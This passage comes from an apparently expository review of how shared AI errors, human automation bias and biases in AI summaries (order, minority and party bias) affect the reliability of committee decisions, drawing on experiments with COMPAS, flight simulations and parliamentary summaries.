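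Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided this difficulty by using a task without future events. Nine models from seven companies, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025), read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The mean correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, no better than the best single model, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. Using models from different companies hardly helped. Models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies.

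Human panels did better on Kohli's measure, with ten people counting as 4.0 to 5.8 voices. However, the comparison favours people because the right answer to each question was the one most of 100 human annotators had given, so the human crowd as a whole could never be wrong.

Asking one model repeatedly adds even less information than asking different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) is based on 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked the models for quantities that can only be estimated, and they measured errors in powers of ten. Thirty answers from the same model were worth as much as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models were worth as much as 1.65.

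The analysis separates two meanings of "independence". A single model's answers to the same question vary independently around that model's average answer. But this average is often far from the truth, and asking again only estimates that average more precisely. When the models debated one another for three rounds, the spread of their answers shrank by 93 per cent, but their shared error did not change.

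Newer models have since replaced those used in all three experiments. More capable models are right more often, but their remaining errors are not necessarily more varied. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite two studies from 2025 in which the errors of more capable models were more alike.

### Whether people take on the AI's errors

Correlated models are a problem for a committee only if its members adopt the models' errors. Research on human crowds gives some reason to expect that they will. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied people influenced by one another's estimates. According to Fortuna and Bertalanič's summary, social influence makes estimates converge without making them more accurate. This convergence makes the group look more certain than before.

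Influence can also help. Carro and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Becker and others in which it increased accuracy and reduced political polarisation. A 2017 study by Becker and others found that the effect depends on who influences whom. These results are compatible if convergence helps when people move towards those who know more and does harm when they move towards whatever they happened to hear. An AI that every member consults is more like an opinion leader than a colleague in a discussion, because it can influence all of them at once even if none of them influences it.

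Spiro looked for such influence in the 179 Metaculus forecasting questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). But forecasts also move towards the truth as news comes in, and the models' answers tend to lie in that direction too. Once Spiro allowed for this, the community had moved an estimated 2.3 per cent of the way towards the models' answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 per cent away from the models' answers to 7.3 per cent towards them, so Spiro detected no transfer of the models' biases to people.

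The study could easily have missed an effect. If the true effect was as small as the estimate, a study of this size had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting it, and Spiro calculates that about 500 questions would be needed for a good chance. An effect was also unlikely in this setting, because Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models (an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three) and so had little to gain by copying them. None of the three models had been released by February 2023, so their answers stood in for those of the early ChatGPT. The result is good evidence that skilled forecasters did not copy AI answers wholesale in ChatGPT's first months, but a council that knows 2,000 letters only through a summary is in a very different position.

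Another of Spiro's findings may matter more for correction. When Spiro sorted the questions into five subject areas, the community's errors from before ChatGPT followed much the same pattern as the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87). On technology, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points. Five areas are very few, and the resemblance disappeared on questions settled later, though that change may be noise. But if models pick up common human biases from the text they learn from, the nine-member example makes the committee look better than it would be. The example assumes that members' own judgement is as good as usual on the questions the AI gets wrong, but the same questions may mislead both.

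A group can give an AI too much weight even when each member uses it sensibly. According to *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, this happens because each expert finds the AI's forecast useful and includes it, so the average counts it many times. If ten experts each give the AI half the weight in their own forecast, it supplies half of the average, as much as all ten experts combined. The paper corrects for this by shifting the average of the AI-assisted forecasts towards or away from the average of the experts' initial forecasts. In three laboratory experiments, this was at least as accurate as the experts with the AI, the experts without it and the AI alone. The method requires a record of the experts' initial forecasts, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also favours keeping human and AI judgements separate until someone combines them.

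*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to use an AI and found the opposite of what the nine-member example predicts. In it, 336 medical students at a hospital in China judged whether growths on 30 lung scans were cancerous. The AI, an image-recognition system from the company LinkDoc rather than a language model, was right on 25 of the 30. Students were right 68 per cent of the time without the AI, 75 per cent when they had it during the test, and 81 per cent when they had also trained with it.

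For every mistake, the researchers counted how many of the other 83 students in the same group had also made it. The average was 47 without the AI and 26 when students had the AI during the test. Part of this drop came from students making fewer mistakes with the AI, but their mistakes also overlapped less. If each group's mistakes had been scattered at random over students and scans, the averages would have been about 27 and 21, so the excess over chance fell from about 20 to about 5. The researchers also simulated committees of three from the students' answers. Without the AI, the committees were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if their errors had been independent. With the AI, they were right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for independent errors.

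One likely reason is that these students' judgements were not independent even without the AI. They had attended the same lecture and were similarly inexperienced, and three of them together did hardly better than one. If the AI helped with scans that would have misled most of them, it removed an error they already shared. In the nine-member example, the members share no errors at the start, so the AI can only add shared errors.

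The students were also fairly good at telling when the AI was wrong. Those who had it only during the test went against its verdict 23 per cent of the time when it was right and 67 per cent of the time when it was wrong. That 67 per cent is above the threshold of one half, while people judging used-car prices with GPT-5.1 fell below it, overturning 39 per cent of wrong advice. If nine people resisted wrong advice as often as the students did and otherwise erred independently, their majority would correct about 86 per cent of the AI's errors. At the car-price rate, it would correct about 25 per cent.

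These two figures are rough, partly because the hospital AI was wrong on only five scans. But they suggest that the first premise can hold for some groups and fail for others, even when their AIs are similarly accurate. The students could look at the scan whenever they doubted the verdict, whereas councillors who have only a summary cannot check it against the letters.

Some of the benefit may remain after people stop using the AI. In a second experiment with 240 students, those who used the AI for the first 15 scans and then worked alone were right on 88 per cent of the last 15, compared with 78 per cent for students who never had the AI. Simulated committees of three were right 93 per cent of the time when drawn from the first group and 82 per cent when drawn from the second.

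### Several advisers and visible disagreement

A committee can also put its question to a panel of AI advisers and look at how they vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that even if the advisers are perfectly independent, a larger panel is more likely to look divided, although its majority is more reliable. This is a difficulty because Condorcet's theorem is about whether the majority is right, while the committee doesn't know the right answer and sees only the votes.

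The paper counts a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999 per cent of questions, yet the panel is divided on about 61 per cent of them. A committee that took division as a sign of trouble would often distrust a panel whose majority is almost always right.

The advisers' accuracy determines whether division or reliability grows faster as the panel gets larger. Suppose each of *K* advisers is right with probability *p*. The chance of a wrong majority then shrinks roughly as (2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))^*K*, and the chance that the panel is not divided shrinks roughly as *p*^*K*. The two shrink at the same rate when 4(1 − *p*) = *p*, or *p* = 0.8. If *p* is below 0.8, a divided panel eventually becomes at least as likely as a correct majority. This takes 6 advisers at 60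 per cent accuracy, 14 at 70 per cent and 32 at 75 per cent. If *p* is 0.8 or higher, a divided panel is always less likely than a correct majority.

A committee therefore learns more from the size of the majority than from the fact of disagreement. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 94 per cent of the time. If they split eight to six, the chance that the eight are right drops to about 84 per cent, so it is reasonable to lose some confidence but still side with the majority. Sasahara and colleagues leave open how people respond to such splits. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with panels of three and five AI advisers.

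Correlated errors cause the reverse problem by making agreement weaker evidence than it seems. If nine independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time all agree, they are wrong about once in 2,000 times. Kohli's nine models were each right about 68 per cent of the time, but when they all agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people, alone and in small groups, often treated correlated signals as independent, so a committee may well give a unanimous panel too much weight.

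The same thing happens inside the committee of nine that shares one AI. Without the AI, its members vote unanimously on 4 per cent of questions. When they each follow the 80-per-cent-accurate AI half the time, they do so on 19 per cent, and about one in 46 of their unanimous votes is wrong, instead of one in 2,000. Sasahara and colleagues propose testing for such hidden dependence by checking whether a panel splits less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would. Easy questions also reduce splits, so the test requires knowing how difficult the questions were and how accurate each adviser is.

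## Automation bias in groups

In the example of the nine-member committee, each member follows the AI half the time, whether it is right or wrong, and never talks to the others. Members of real committees do talk, and one may notice what another has missed. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people working together catch more of a machine's mistakes than people working alone.

### Two kinds of error

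Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. This happens if the summary for the town council leaves out residents who could no longer reach the doctor and no councillor thinks to ask about them. In a commission error, people follow a wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Councillors make this error if the summary wrongly lists most shopkeepers as in favour of the closure and they repeat this without reading any of the letters.

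The same wrong vote can have other causes. One is justified trust. A councillor who has checked fifty of the AI's claims against the letters and found one mistake has good reason to believe the next claim, even if it is false. Another cause is conformity, as when a councillor knows from the letters that the claim is false but keeps quiet because everyone else accepts it. People also conform when no AI is involved. *More Isn't Always Better* recounts Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people went along with a unanimous group's wrong answer on 37 per cent of trials, although the right answer was plain to see. A third cause is groupthink, in which the wish to agree keeps a whole group from looking for objections.

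Members' reliance on an AI can combine with their reliance on each other. If one councillor copies the AI and four others copy that councillor, the council has followed the AI even though only one member relied on it directly. Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which does not quite cover this case. For a group, it is more useful to ask how often its decisions follow a wrong output, and whether its members would have followed wrong outputs less often if they had decided alone.

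### Two-person crews

Much of the early research concerned aircraft, where computers were taking over tasks such as navigation and fault detection. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to do. The aid, a scripted program, handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

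Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.2 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, almost exactly the aid's own score, against 83.7 for students without it. They underestimated how many events the aid announced, putting the figure at 81 per cent on average when it was 94 per cent.

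In a second experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in crews of two, all with the aid. Both crew members had to watch the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version, describes crews and solo performers as equally likely to make both kinds of error.

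If each crew member had missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six) and the two had watched independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. A small benefit could have gone undetected in an experiment of this size, but probably not one that large. The co-pilot's arithmetic may explain part of the result, and the participants were students. Automation bias also occurred in crews of trained pilots in a parallel NASA simulation, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

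Skitka also varied the training. Participants who were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map obeyed, on average, 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they must check obeyed 3.31, and those taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them obeyed 2.59. Only the third kind of training made a reliable difference, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made none. No training reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because people can check a wrong instruction but have no reason to look when an announcement is missing. A committee would likewise find it easier to verify a claim in a summary than to notice a missing one.

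*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports two experiments in which students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect, although the accountability pilots themselves felt did matter. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, so these results do not show that a committee would check more if told it would have to answer for its decision.

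### Sharing the work of checking

Diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task because others share it, is a likely reason the second crew member added so little. People may then put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. The crew experiment cannot confirm this explanation because it recorded mistakes, not how often anyone looked at the gauges.

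*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews experiments that measured effort. In simulated chemical plants, people checked an automated system's decisions less often when they had a partner than when they worked alone. In one of these experiments, two partners together did not check significantly more decisions than one person alone.

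People can also hand responsibility to the machine. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" obeyed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events it didn't announce (0.44). Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, found social loafing among people who searched circuit boards for defects after a reliable robot had inspected them. Members of a committee that uses an AI can therefore make less effort because they count on the AI and also because they count on one another.

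Adding a person can still help. In two experiments without AI, Cymek had people search images for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in sequence, much as two radiologists read the same mammogram. The second inspector spent less time searching when the first one's marks were visible, but showed no sign of loafing when they were hidden. In both cases, the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

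### Groups judging the risk of reoffending

The crews' aid showed them which button to press, whereas committees more often have to weigh a recommendation in discussion. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked 326 people on Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The cases were real, from Florida in 2013 and 2014, so the researchers knew the outcomes. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and previous offences, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that many US states have used. COMPAS is not a language model, and its predictions came without reasons.

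Ninety-three participants decided alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups, which had to agree on an answer in a chat room. The researchers planned groups of three, but some people dropped out or became inactive, leaving 49 groups of three and 43 of two. Everyone first practised on eight cases and learned the outcomes. COMPAS was right on five of them, as were the participants on average, so they had good reason to think it mediocre. They then judged six cases without feedback, drawn from a pool on which COMPAS was right 57 per cent of the time.

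Groups agreed with COMPAS in 73 per cent of cases and individuals in 60 per cent, a difference of about half a standard deviation. When COMPAS was right, groups followed it 76 per cent of the time and individuals 63 per cent. When it was wrong, groups followed it 68 per cent of the time and individuals 53 per cent, which gives correction rates of 32 and 47 per cent. Groups were accurate in 57.8 per cent of cases and individuals in 55.3 per cent. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, because the groups' extra agreement helped when COMPAS was right and did harm when it was wrong. Discussion did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Groups followed right advice 8 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and individuals 10 points more often.

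When groups did overturn a wrong prediction, they were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale), though the difference was barely statistically significant. Individuals were also 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. This is surprising, since COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants, and groups followed its predictions more than individuals did. The other fairness measures showed no reliable difference between groups and individuals.

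### How the AI entered the discussion

The chat logs may help explain why the groups agreed more with COMPAS. Many groups began with its prediction, so members argued about whether the machine was right before they had formed a view of the defendant. In other groups, members used the prediction to support an opinion they already held, or brought it up partway through. Some groups never mentioned it. In one group, a member leaned towards predicting that a man charged with stealing a car would reoffend, another disagreed, and the third wrote: "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

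Another group, however, rejected the machine's prediction that the defendant would reoffend. One member was undecided and noted the prediction, but a second objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was as a juvenile, and the others agreed. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups tend to accept the AI's advice when all members have weak opinions that conflict, but reject it when someone has a strong reason to disagree.

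Tie-breaking can raise a group's reliance on AI even if no member trusts it more than before. Suppose two people each agree with the AI 60 per cent of the time, independently. They both reject its answer in only 16 per cent of cases. If they follow the AI whenever they disagree with each other, the pair ends up with the AI's answer 84 per cent of the time. Three people who vote by majority do so only 65 per cent of the time. The same calculation for the experiment's mix of two- and three-person groups comes close to what the groups did:

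| Share of cases in which people followed COMPAS | Individuals | Groups | Calculation with COMPAS as tie-breaker for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 60% | 73% | 74% |
| COMPAS right | 63% | 76% | 77% |
| COMPAS wrong | 53% | 68% | 65% |

The match does not prove that tie-breaking caused the difference. The groups had to agree unanimously, and Chiang and colleagues do not report separate results for groups of two and groups of three. Another possible explanation is that groups saw the COMPAS prediction twice and individuals only once, because every group's chat opened with a message from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated it. But the calculation shows that the rule for settling disagreements matters. A committee with an even number of members that lets the AI decide tied votes in effect gives it a casting vote.

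After the experiment, participants divided the credit or blame for each decision among those involved. People in groups also gave the AI slightly more credit for correct decisions than people who had worked alone did (0.96 against 0.89, where 1 is an equal share). They did not blame it significantly more for wrong decisions.

Chiang and colleagues also examined whether groups relied less on the AI when their members thought differently. Before the main experiment, they measured how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected each person's predictions. They called a group highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposite directions. These groups followed COMPAS 60 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the other groups. This is some evidence against the tie-breaking explanation, because people who think differently should need a tie-breaker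 more often.

However, the diverse groups were no more accurate. When two defendants differed only in race, these groups tended to rate the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend, while other groups rated the two about the same. Only 13 of the 92 groups counted as diverse, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. A committee that recruits members for their different outlooks may agree less with the AI without making better decisions.

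### Teams that solved puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite pattern in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. Master's students in Milan solved 19 logic puzzles, some alone and some in teams of four, with advice from what looked like a GPT-style chatbot. The researchers had written its answers and explanations in advance. It was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles, including the first nine, so that students would come to trust it before it made a mistake.

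All students first answered alone. Some teams then saw the AI's advice and discussed it, while others agreed on a joint answer before seeing it. Teams that saw the advice first gave the right final answer 79 per cent of the time, and teams that talked first did so 75 per cent of the time. Students working alone with the AI were right 69 per cent of the time, about the same as the AI's own 68 per cent. The teams also showed less automation bias than the students working alone, defined in the study as giving up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Teams that talked first showed less of this bias than teams that saw the advice first, but they were also more likely to reject good advice.

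This evidence is thin. The paper reports 22 students working alone and six teams, though its statistics fit seven teams. Neither kind of team was significantly more accurate than the AI. For the teams that talked before getting the AI's advice, combining the members' separate answers would have solved 50 per cent of the puzzles. Discussion raised this to about 58 per cent, and the AI's advice then raised it to 75 per cent. The advice thus added more than the discussion did, although the teams had only a minute for each.

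With the AI's help, crews caught about as many errors as solo performers, groups judging defendants caught fewer than individuals, and puzzle teams probably caught more. The most plausible explanation is that the tasks differ. A student who sees why an answer to a puzzle is wrong can show the others, much as groups do in the Wason card task. But nobody can show that a particular defendant will not reoffend, so an argument against COMPAS remains one opinion among several. The simulated chatbot also explained its answers, so a team could find a flaw in the explanation, while COMPAS gave only a prediction.

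The procedures and the groups differed too. The students committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas people in the COMPAS experiment saw the prediction along with the case. Natali's teams had four members in the same room, while Chiang's had two or three strangers in a chat room, who earned a bonus for each correct answer. The measures also differ, because someone who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong in agreement with the AI counts as over-relying in Chiang's study but not as biased in Natali's. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

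None of these experiments used a current language model. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such puzzles, but the remaining mistakes could be harder to catch, because people who rarely see an AI fail have less reason to look for failures. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. An AI can also support a group without recommending an answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a language model guided the discussion in some of 138 groups and raised the rate of correct consensus from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent.

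### When several AIs give advice

A committee might consult several AIs if a single one has too much influence. *More Isn't Always Better* tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers, but on people deciding alone, not on committees. In the main experiment, 260 people in Japan judged 50 cases each. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read the panel's advice and answered again. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and was right 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4o (2024) put the reasons for each adviser's prediction into words.

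With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71 to 74 per cent on the income task and from about 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. When three advisers unanimously gave a wrong answer on income, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when the advisers split two to one in favour of the wrong answer. The figures were 42 and 75 per cent for reoffending, and 32 and 65 per cent for dating.

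With five advisers, even one dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on two of the three tasks. On the reoffending task, people who had initially disagreed with the majority switched 67 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous, 38 per cent when it split four to one and 21 per cent when it split three to two. With the closest splits, however, people's accuracy did not improve significantly after they read the advice, and on two tasks they became less confident.

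Some of this may have been reasonable use of evidence rather than conformity. When three independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, they are right about 93 per cent of the time when they all agree, but the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time when they split. The advisers here were not independent, since the researchers trained them on the same data, but their agreement was still a good sign that they were right. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that people both used the majority as evidence and felt pressure to join it. Some participants described such pressure, but the statistical support is weak, because people who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of nine combinations of task and panel size. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone did not change accuracy or reliance on any task.

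### When it is reasonable to follow the AI

A defender of AI-prepared decisions can object that it is not a bias to follow a system more accurate than oneself. COMPAS was right on 57 per cent of the defendants in the main part of Chiang's experiment. In a pilot study, people without AI were right on only 47.5 per cent of the same cases. A group that could not tell COMPAS's correct predictions from its wrong ones would have done best to accept them all.

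People can also follow an AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* analyses datasets in which the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. People rejected 80 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, but they also seldom accepted correct advice when they had disagreed with it. Decisions became more accurate when a second person, working independently, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI, although the second person rejected only 47 per cent of the wrong advice.

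The objection is right about accuracy, and agreement with the AI is as poor a measure of bias as it is of control. Researchers can distinguish bias from justified trust by comparing people who see the AI's answers with people who judge the same questions without them, separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) made this comparison for people working alone on tutoring decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more mistakes than those who had no AI. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdict, tutors got 66 per cent of these questions wrong and others about 76 per cent.

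The same comparison is possible for COMPAS. In the pilot study, people without the AI gave the same answer as COMPAS in 42.3 per cent of cases. Together with their accuracy and that of COMPAS, this fixes how often they were right on each kind of case:

| Share of decisions that were right | Without AI | Individuals with COMPAS | Groups with COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS right | 41% | 63% | 76% |
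| COMPAS wrong | 56% | 47% | 32% |
| All cases | 47.5% | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The AI made people more accurate overall, so relying on it was reasonable. But it also led them to get some cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right, and this loss was greater in groups. The defender is right about the first and last rows, but premise 1 of the argument for human control, that groups correct the AI's mistakes, depends on the second row.

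These figures do not measure whether people looked at the evidence before following the AI. Another of Skitka's experiments removed the need to search for it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with one failing engine. The computer indicated one engine and the gauges indicated the other, and the students read how reliable each source was before deciding which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source, and they showed no significant preference for the computer when both were equally reliable. Skitka concludes that people made the earlier commission errors mainly because they did not check the gauges, not because they saw them and trusted the computer more. Researchers can test this directly by recording what people consult, as the chemical-plant experiments did. In a council, they could count how many of the original letters each member opens before the vote.

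The COMPAS experiment by Chiang and colleagues also had no groups that worked without the AI. If three people were each right on 56 per cent of the cases that COMPAS got wrong, and erred independently, their majority would be right on about 59 per cent of those cases. Discussion might have raised or lowered that figure. Without groups that worked unaided, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 59 and 32 per cent is due to COMPAS and how much to the way these groups reached agreement.

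## What is lost when AI summarises and sorts the evidence

The people who judged defendants with COMPAS could read eight facts about each case, and Skitka's students could look at the gauges. A committee that receives only a summary has no underlying evidence to check it against. The committee has to rely on the second premise of the defence, that the substance of the evidence stays intact when AI prepares it.

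Any summary loses detail. Two pages cannot hold 2,000 letters, and much of what disappears is repetition. But four kinds of loss can change a decision, and the council that is considering whether to close its high street could suffer all of them:

- A view left out. Forty residents write that they could no longer reach the doctor, and the summary does not mention it.
- A view misstated. The summary puts most shopkeepers in favour of the closure when most are against.
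- A disagreement smoothed over. Half the letters support the closure and half oppose it, and the summary reports that residents want a safer and livelier high street.
- A contributor filtered out before the count. Software removes 300 letters as duplicates because they share a paragraph, although each sender had added reasons of their own.

People who read only the summary cannot see the first loss, because a summary that omits the doctor could be word for word the same as an accurate summary of letters that never mentioned the doctor. A councillor might still think of the doctor, but only from knowing the town. Readers can sometimes notice the other losses. They can check a misstated claim, vague wording may prompt them to ask a question, and they can tell that letters were filtered out if the report gives both the number received and the number analysed.

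### Minority opinions in summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measured how well AI summaries reflect individual people's opinions. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, includes 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions, with a different group of 300 people answering each one. The questions covered subjects such as tariffs, refugees and tipping. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 (both 2025), wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion on one question, read a summary and rated how well it reflected their view, among other things.

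The researchers trained a small language model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries scored lower on representing people who said yes, by up to 0.08 on whether tariffs would help the country and by about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

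The researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, such as the view that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Across all ten original questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while the gap for randomly chosen opinions was about 0.001. Summaries under-represented both people with unusual opinions and people who felt they were in a minority, and there was little overlap between the two groups.

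These gaps are systematic but modest. The scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to eight points on the scale people used, where ratings ran from 1 to 5, so 0.036 is about 0.3 of a rating point and 0.08 is about 0.6. The average doesn't show how the loss is distributed. The gap would be 0.036 if every unusual opinion were slightly weakened, or if one in ten lost ten times as much and the others lost nothing. Some of these losses are also acceptable, since a policymaker doesn't need to know that one respondent uses AI to help ferment kombucha.

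Using a better model made little difference to this bias. The 18 models ranged from a tiny version of Qwen3 to GPT-5, and their average gaps for unusual opinions ranged from 0.031 to 0.040. Newer models have since replaced all of them, but these results give little reason to expect the gap to close as models improve.

The trained judge is the main weakness of the evidence. Its scores for how well a summary represents a person correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. If it underrates unusual or hesitant opinions, part of the gap comes from the judge rather than the summaries. General-purpose language models did worse, never reaching a correlation of 0.4. An operator who asks a second AI whether the first one's summary is fair therefore gets a weak check. Some of the disagreement between AI and human ratings may be ordinary variation between people, which the study could not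 measure because only one person rated each item.

The researchers gave GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B (both 2025) up to 1,000 opinions at a time and found no consistent advantage for those at the beginning, middle or end of the input.

### Speakers in the European Parliament

Order mattered much more in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025). In this study, five models summarised 50 parliamentary debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in all. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3, all from 2024 or 2025.

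Summaries are often scored by how closely their wording or meaning matches the original. Cunningham and colleagues use an invented debate about spending money on doughnuts to show why this misses misstatements. When they swapped the positions of a supporter and an opponent, a standard similarity score fell only from 0.79 to 0.72, still above the 0.62 for a correct paraphrase. They therefore had another model, Qwen3, extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, and compared this with what the speaker actually said. On this measure, the swap lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.50. Three human experts checked 30 of the extractions and found 96 per cent of them accurate and complete.

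The Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and often left out those in the middle altogether. GPT-5 showed little bias of this kind. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not help. Summarising in stages did. In the version with the most stages, the model first noted each speech's issues, positions, arguments and proposals under separate headings, then summarised each heading across all speeches, and finally combined the four results. The study's regression coefficients give the following predicted scores for three of the models:

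| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, in one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, in one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, in one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in stages | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 worked in stages, the gap between the first speaker and the middle one narrowed from 0.29 to 0.12, partly because the first speaker did worse. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since the worst-placed speaker did better with GPT-5 working in one step than the middle speaker did with Claude working in stages.

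Two other biases remained. The summaries represented speakers of languages with less text online less faithfully than English speakers. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so some of the loss may have happened in translation, before any AI was involved. The Claude models' summaries also covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more completely than others. Phi-4's summaries did the same, but only after summarising in stages had reduced the order bias. Before that, they left out too many speakers for any difference between parties to show.

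The summaries showed party bias mainly by leaving out more of what the other parties' speakers had said. They did not distort it noticeably more. A reader could check every sentence against the transcript, find each one true, and still not notice that one side had received less space.

The two studies may disagree about order because they count different things. DeliberationBank counts an opinion from the middle of the list as represented if the summary contains it, even if the model took it from someone near the top. Cunningham and colleagues counted a point only if the summary attributed it to the speaker. Order should therefore do the most harm to views that only one or two people hold, since few or no other letters contain them. The choice of models may also matter, as GPT-5 showed little order bias in the parliamentary study either.

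### How Britain's Consult sorts responses

Governments more often use AI to sort consultation responses than to write a single summary of them. Consult, a tool built by the British government's Incubator for AI, proposes a list of themes for each consultation question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns the themes to every response. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a government announcement, reports that in a 2025 review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so they can only have checked a sample.

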